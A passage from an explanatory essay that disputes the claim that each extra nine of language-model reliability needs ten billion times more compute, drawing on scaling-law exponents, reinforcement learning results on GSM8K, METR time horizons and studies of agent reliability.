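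The coin example is also an answer to their complaint about consistency, the requirement that a numerical method reach the right answer as resources grow without limit. For a program that predicts probabilities, the right answer is the true probability, and predicting it gives a loss equal to the floor. A model whose loss approaches its floor can therefore be consistent, provided the floor comes from the text and not from a limit of the model.

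Succi and colleagues argue that small exponents are unavoidable, citing Sharma and Kaplan's formula of 4/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data varies. The formula gives an exponent below 0.1 when d is more than 40. They put d near 100 for language models and expect rough, turbulent data to lower the exponent further. But the formula describes an error that vanishes in a large enough network, so it applies to the part of the loss above the floor. Chinchilla's parameter exponent of 0.34 would imply a d of about 12.

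Even with the mistake about the floor corrected, a tenfold cut in avoidable loss takes a million times more compute, which is 10,000 times the hundredfold increase Monte Carlo needs for a tenfold cut in error. Whether developers can keep achieving such increases depends on how fast effective compute grows. Forethought cites estimates that more compute and better algorithms together raise it about 12-fold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes five and a half years, a ten-billionfold increase more than nine, and a 10^20-fold increase more than 18.

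### What loss leaves out

Coveney and Succi draw a conclusion about reliability from measurements of loss, but their own caveat removes the link between the two. Krajewski and colleagues fitted accuracy directly and estimated that going from 90% to 99% takes less than ten billion times as much compute on all twelve benchmarks, though every estimate is an extrapolation.

Using a single exponent for every task is just as doubtful. A factor of ten billion fits none of the four fields Baidu studied. A language model has to recall rare facts, write working code and solve equations, and there is no reason to expect its failures at these tasks to fall at the same rate.

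*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes a similar argument using accuracy instead of loss. It calculates that each tenfold increase in compute adds only one to two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. But its fitted curve levels off at about 95%, so much of the slowdown reflects that ceiling. The gain from each tenfold increase shrinks with an exponent of 0.554, so the distance to the ceiling must shrink at the same rate. On this curve, a model needs only 64 times more compute to get ten times closer to the ceiling, but no amount of compute can raise its accuracy from 90% to 99%, because 99% is above the ceiling.

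### Extending the line by ten powers of ten

Kaplan and colleagues' compute curve covers eight powers of ten in compute. The ten-billionfold claim requires extending the curve by another ten powers of ten, and the version with an exponent of 0.05 requires extending it by twenty. Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to fail much sooner.

The true multiple could be lower or higher than ten billion. One of the two-part fits in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* has an exponent of 0.115 for small models, which would give a multiple of 5 × 10^8, and 0.032 for large ones, which would give about 10^31. A change in training method could also move developers onto a different curve long before they had used ten billion times more compute.

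### Progress outside pre-training

Coveney and Succi treat more pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as the main way to improve a language model. This leaves out much of the improvement on school mathematics problems. Marin's largest Delphi model, trained with 10^23 FLOP, solved 25.9% of the GSM8K problems, while the best current models, which also go through reinforcement learning, solve nearly all such problems. Any score above 92.6% cuts Delphi's error rate more than tenfold.

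That cut did not take ten billion times more compute. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. If the largest training runs have grown fourfold a year since then, they now use about 10^27 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as Delphi. At an exponent of 0.05, that increase in compute lowers the loss by only 37%. The rest of the improvement must come from how changes in loss affect the answers, better data and methods, and the additional training.

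This example is favourable because software can check the answer to a mathematics problem, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply, and because developers have had years to collect similar problems. It doesn't contradict what Coveney and Succi wrote about plain language models, since they excluded reasoning models. But it shows that their multiple can't be used to forecast the reliability of the systems people now use.

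### Longer tasks and measured nines

The evidence from 2026 is much stronger for growing capability than for additional nines. *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks each model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task at which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that horizons had begun growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributes the speedup to the expansion of reinforcement learning. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizable share of compute.

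In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still fast and was becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on work that requires judgment than on coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

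METR's results do not fit the assumption that models fail at random, at a constant rate per minute of work. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If models did fail at a constant rate, ten times the horizon would mean a tenth of the failures on any short task, or one nine a year. But much of the growth in horizons may come from models learning to do tasks that they always failed before, which is little evidence of how often they fail at tasks they can already do.

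METR reports horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%. A full evaluation has about 1,000 runs, six for each task. A model that succeeded 99% of the time would fail only about ten runs, and a single broken task could account for six of those failures. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are alike. But 99% success allows only a twentieth as many failures as 80%, so METR is extrapolating across more than a full nine.

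Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. Their reliability score doesn't count nines but combines measures such as whether a model gets the same result each time, whether it performs as well when instructions are reworded, and how well its confidence predicts its errors. Two models that are both wrong 10% of the time can therefore score differently. A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts at every task scores 0.64 for consistency of outcome, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth scores 1. The error rate can also fall while the reliability score stays flat.

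*New Paper*, a blog post about the study, estimates that AI agents working alone in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the nature of their failures stops mattering, and expresses doubt that current agents are on track. An agent that starts at 99% would need one to three more nines. If each nine takes ten billion times more compute, three nines would take 10^30 times more. Even at GSM8K's exponent of 0.37, the steepest of Krajewski and colleagues' twelve, three nines would take more than 100 million times more compute.
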